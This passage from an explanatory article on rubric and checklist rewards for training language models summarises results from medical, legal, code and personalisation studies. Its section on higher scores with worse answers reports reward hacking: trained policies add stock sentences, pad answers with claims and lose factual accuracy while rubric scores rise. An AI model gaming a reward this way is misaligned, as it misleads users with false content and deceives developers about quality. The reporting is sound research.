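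A rubric that states the right number makes accuracy much easier to judge, because the judge only has to look for that number in the answer. The number comes from a reference answer given to the model that writes the rubric, so any mistake in the reference answer becomes part of the reward.

### How well do rubrics work?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI judge that simply scored each answer from 1 to 10. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

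| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points to the judge's overall score, and together they added 12. Rubrics written by people were no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer.

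The wording of the items mattered more. In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues gave every prompt the same generic list, with items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it left out what each question required. So a universal checklist of accuracy, relevance and coherence provides little of the benefit of prompt-specific rubrics.

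These results somewhat overstate the advantage of rubrics, because HealthBench itself marks answers with rubrics and the same small model, GPT-4o mini, judged answers in both training and testing. The rubric-trained models did also score up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test than models trained on the judge's overall score. But Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

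*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes that kind of comparison. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and gave every item a weight. An AI judge scored each answer on each item, helped by a program when code could check the item exactly. The weighted scores determined the preferred answer in each pair, and a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on these pairs with DPO.

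Training with checklist feedback raised the model's score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with two leading reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5. Using the same AI judge without a checklist lowered it to 76.1, which is good evidence that the gain came from the checklist and not only the judge. On IFEval, which tests exact requirements that a program can check, checklists improved the score slightly and both reward models lowered it. Checklists were the only source of feedback that helped on all five benchmarks.

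The contrast between separate criteria and overall preferences is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because one of the two reward models, ArmoRM, also predicts several named qualities and combines them.

Legal questions are a harder test. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, a program or language model scored the answers, and a person then checked the preferred answer against the rubric. The researchers tested how often AI judges picked the preferred answer with no help, with a rubric the judge had just written itself, and with a reference answer:

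| Judge | No help | Own rubric | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

Writing a rubric first made almost no difference to most judges and made Kimi K2.5 much worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models fell back on broad criteria such as clarity and completeness. Reference answers helped every judge, but partly because the annotators had used the same answers to write the rubrics on which the labels were based.

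The legal and medical results are consistent if a rubric works mainly by giving the judge information it lacks about a particular question. A rubric that a model writes from a good reference answer adds such information, which a rubric written by the judge itself can't do. The legal study didn't test whether the annotators' rubrics would have helped the judges, and it measured judging, not training.

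### Higher scores, worse answers

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. If the full answer about the tablets ended with the stock sentence "Always consult a pharmacist before crushing tablets," its reward would rise from 0.3 to 0.8. An answer that satisfied all three items but also recommended grapefruit juice, which can make some medicines dangerously strong, would get a perfect 1.0 because no item mentions the juice.

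Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems. To find the judge's mistakes, they asked three stronger models whether answers deserved the credit they had newly earned on rubric items during training. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

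Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, implied something it should have stated, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes. This casts some doubt on the gains Gunjal and colleagues reported, since they used that model as their judge.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had three leading AI models compare its answers with those from before rubric training. With the rubrics in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also scored individual qualities from 1 to 7:

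| Quality | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on its avoiding a fault or being verifiably true. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. So the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

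The judges in this comparison were language models, which usually favour longer answers, so length bias can't explain why they preferred the shorter originals. But no people compared the answers, each training run was done only once, and the link to the balance of the rubrics is only a correlation.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on clinical rubrics raised coverage of required content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, judged by physicians' criteria, by 28 points. Two AI judges without rubrics preferred the model from before this training. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), an ordinary rubric reward increased the share of wanted content by 15.0 points, but answers avoided unwanted content slightly less often. A revised reward, which also depends on whether each part of an answer is necessary, kept nearly all of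 the gain in wanted content and improved avoidance of unwanted content by 5.7 points.

The checklist method had a similar problem during development. The trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers fixed this by adding a general relevance criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It required the response to address the request directly, leave out off-topic material and suit the context.

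*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves out rubric items during training, so the policy can't depend on any one of them. Developers can at least inspect a fixed rubric. If they find the model recommending grapefruit juice, they can add an item about it, whereas fixing the same fault in an ordinary reward model might require thousands of new comparisons.

### Setting the weights

Someone still has to decide how much each item counts. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the referral beats the full answer about the tablets by 0.7 to 0.3. If the developer thinks practical help matters most and changes the weights to 2, 6 and 2, the full answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

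Gunjal and colleagues found that labeling the importance of each rubric item made little difference in their experiments. Training scored 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. In their best-performing method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, so nobody set numerical weights. This makes the method somewhat less transparent, because the score doesn't show how the judge balanced the items.

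Adding up fixed points also ignores how well each item separates good answers from bad ones. If all the policy's answers already mention the pharmacist, the five points for doing so don't help to rank them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam marking that estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of items it passes. Across four tests, this method beat the usual sum by an average of 1.7 points.

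People's overall choices can supply the weights instead. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant, and the other didn't. The researchers tried to predict the choices in 291 pairs where the participant had a clear preference:

| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
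|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without personal information | 55.0% |
| AI judge with no criteria | 58.1% |
| AI judge with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Written criteria, with weights learned from other participants' choices | 72.8% |

Learning how much each criterion mattered to people made the AI judge much better at predicting their preferences, while naming the criteria alone barely helped. With the learned weights, its accuracy was close to 73.9%, the share of strong preferences that participants repeated three days later. Two of the largest weights were for headings and length, so this method can learn the same stylistic preferences as an ordinary reward model, but a developer can see those weights and reduce them.

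### Human and AI judges with the same criteria

Rubric training depends on AI judges because a policy produces too many answers for people to check. On specific rubric items, the best judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three strongest judges with medical and science experts on whether answers satisfied rubric items. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, which is within the range found between human graders on similar benchmarks. In *LegalRewardBench*, the automatic scoring agreed with a person on the better answer about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people agreed with each other.

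Judges differ more when they have to weigh the criteria. Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of code samples on each item in a shared list of criteria, such as clarity or error handling. They then estimated how much weight developers and 13 AI judges gave each item when choosing a winner. The weights differed significantly on eight items.

In one pair, both programs counted how many days in a row a share price had stayed at or below its current level. One set out the starting case on its own line, which made it clearer, and the other left it implicit, which kept the logic simpler. Five of the eight AI judges that gave consistent verdicts chose the simpler program, while the developer chose the clearer one. They could have made different choices even if they agreed about which program was clearer.

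AI judges have other biases that a list of criteria doesn't remove. Many of the judges in Mittal and colleagues' study changed their verdict when the two samples swapped places. In the study of personal information, an AI judge chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of comparisons, but participants did so in only 45.0%. The judge appears to have treated the use of personal facts as a sign of quality, but some users found it unwelcome.

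This evidence favours having AI judges check specific items and using people's choices to set each item's weight. But it comes from code and personalised answers, and few researchers have made the same comparison for ethics, where people disagree most about the weights.

### Where an overall preference still does well

Everyday conversation is the clearest case where an overall score works better than checklists. On AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary requests, the Skywork reward model improved the trained policy much more than checklists did, although it had made the same policy worse at following exact constraints. An AI judge decides the winners on AlpacaEval, so this is only indirect evidence of what people prefer. But it makes sense that checklists add less when a request has few explicit requirements. For example, a checklist for a comforting message to a friend can require sympathy and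 an offer of help, but a message can include both and still sound cold.

Overall preferences are also easier to collect for some tasks. A rater can choose between two poems without explaining why. Good medical rubrics, however, take a great deal of expert time, as Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Health-SCORE*. A language model can write rubrics cheaply, but the legal results suggest that they may add little without a reliable reference answer.

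Developers can combine these methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a system that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. It did better than either method alone. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) combined rubric scores with an overall preference score in chat, science and medicine. A method designed to balance the two rewards did better than simply adding them or using either one alone. An overall preference score can lower the reward for a bloated or misleading answer even when the rubric has no item for that fault.
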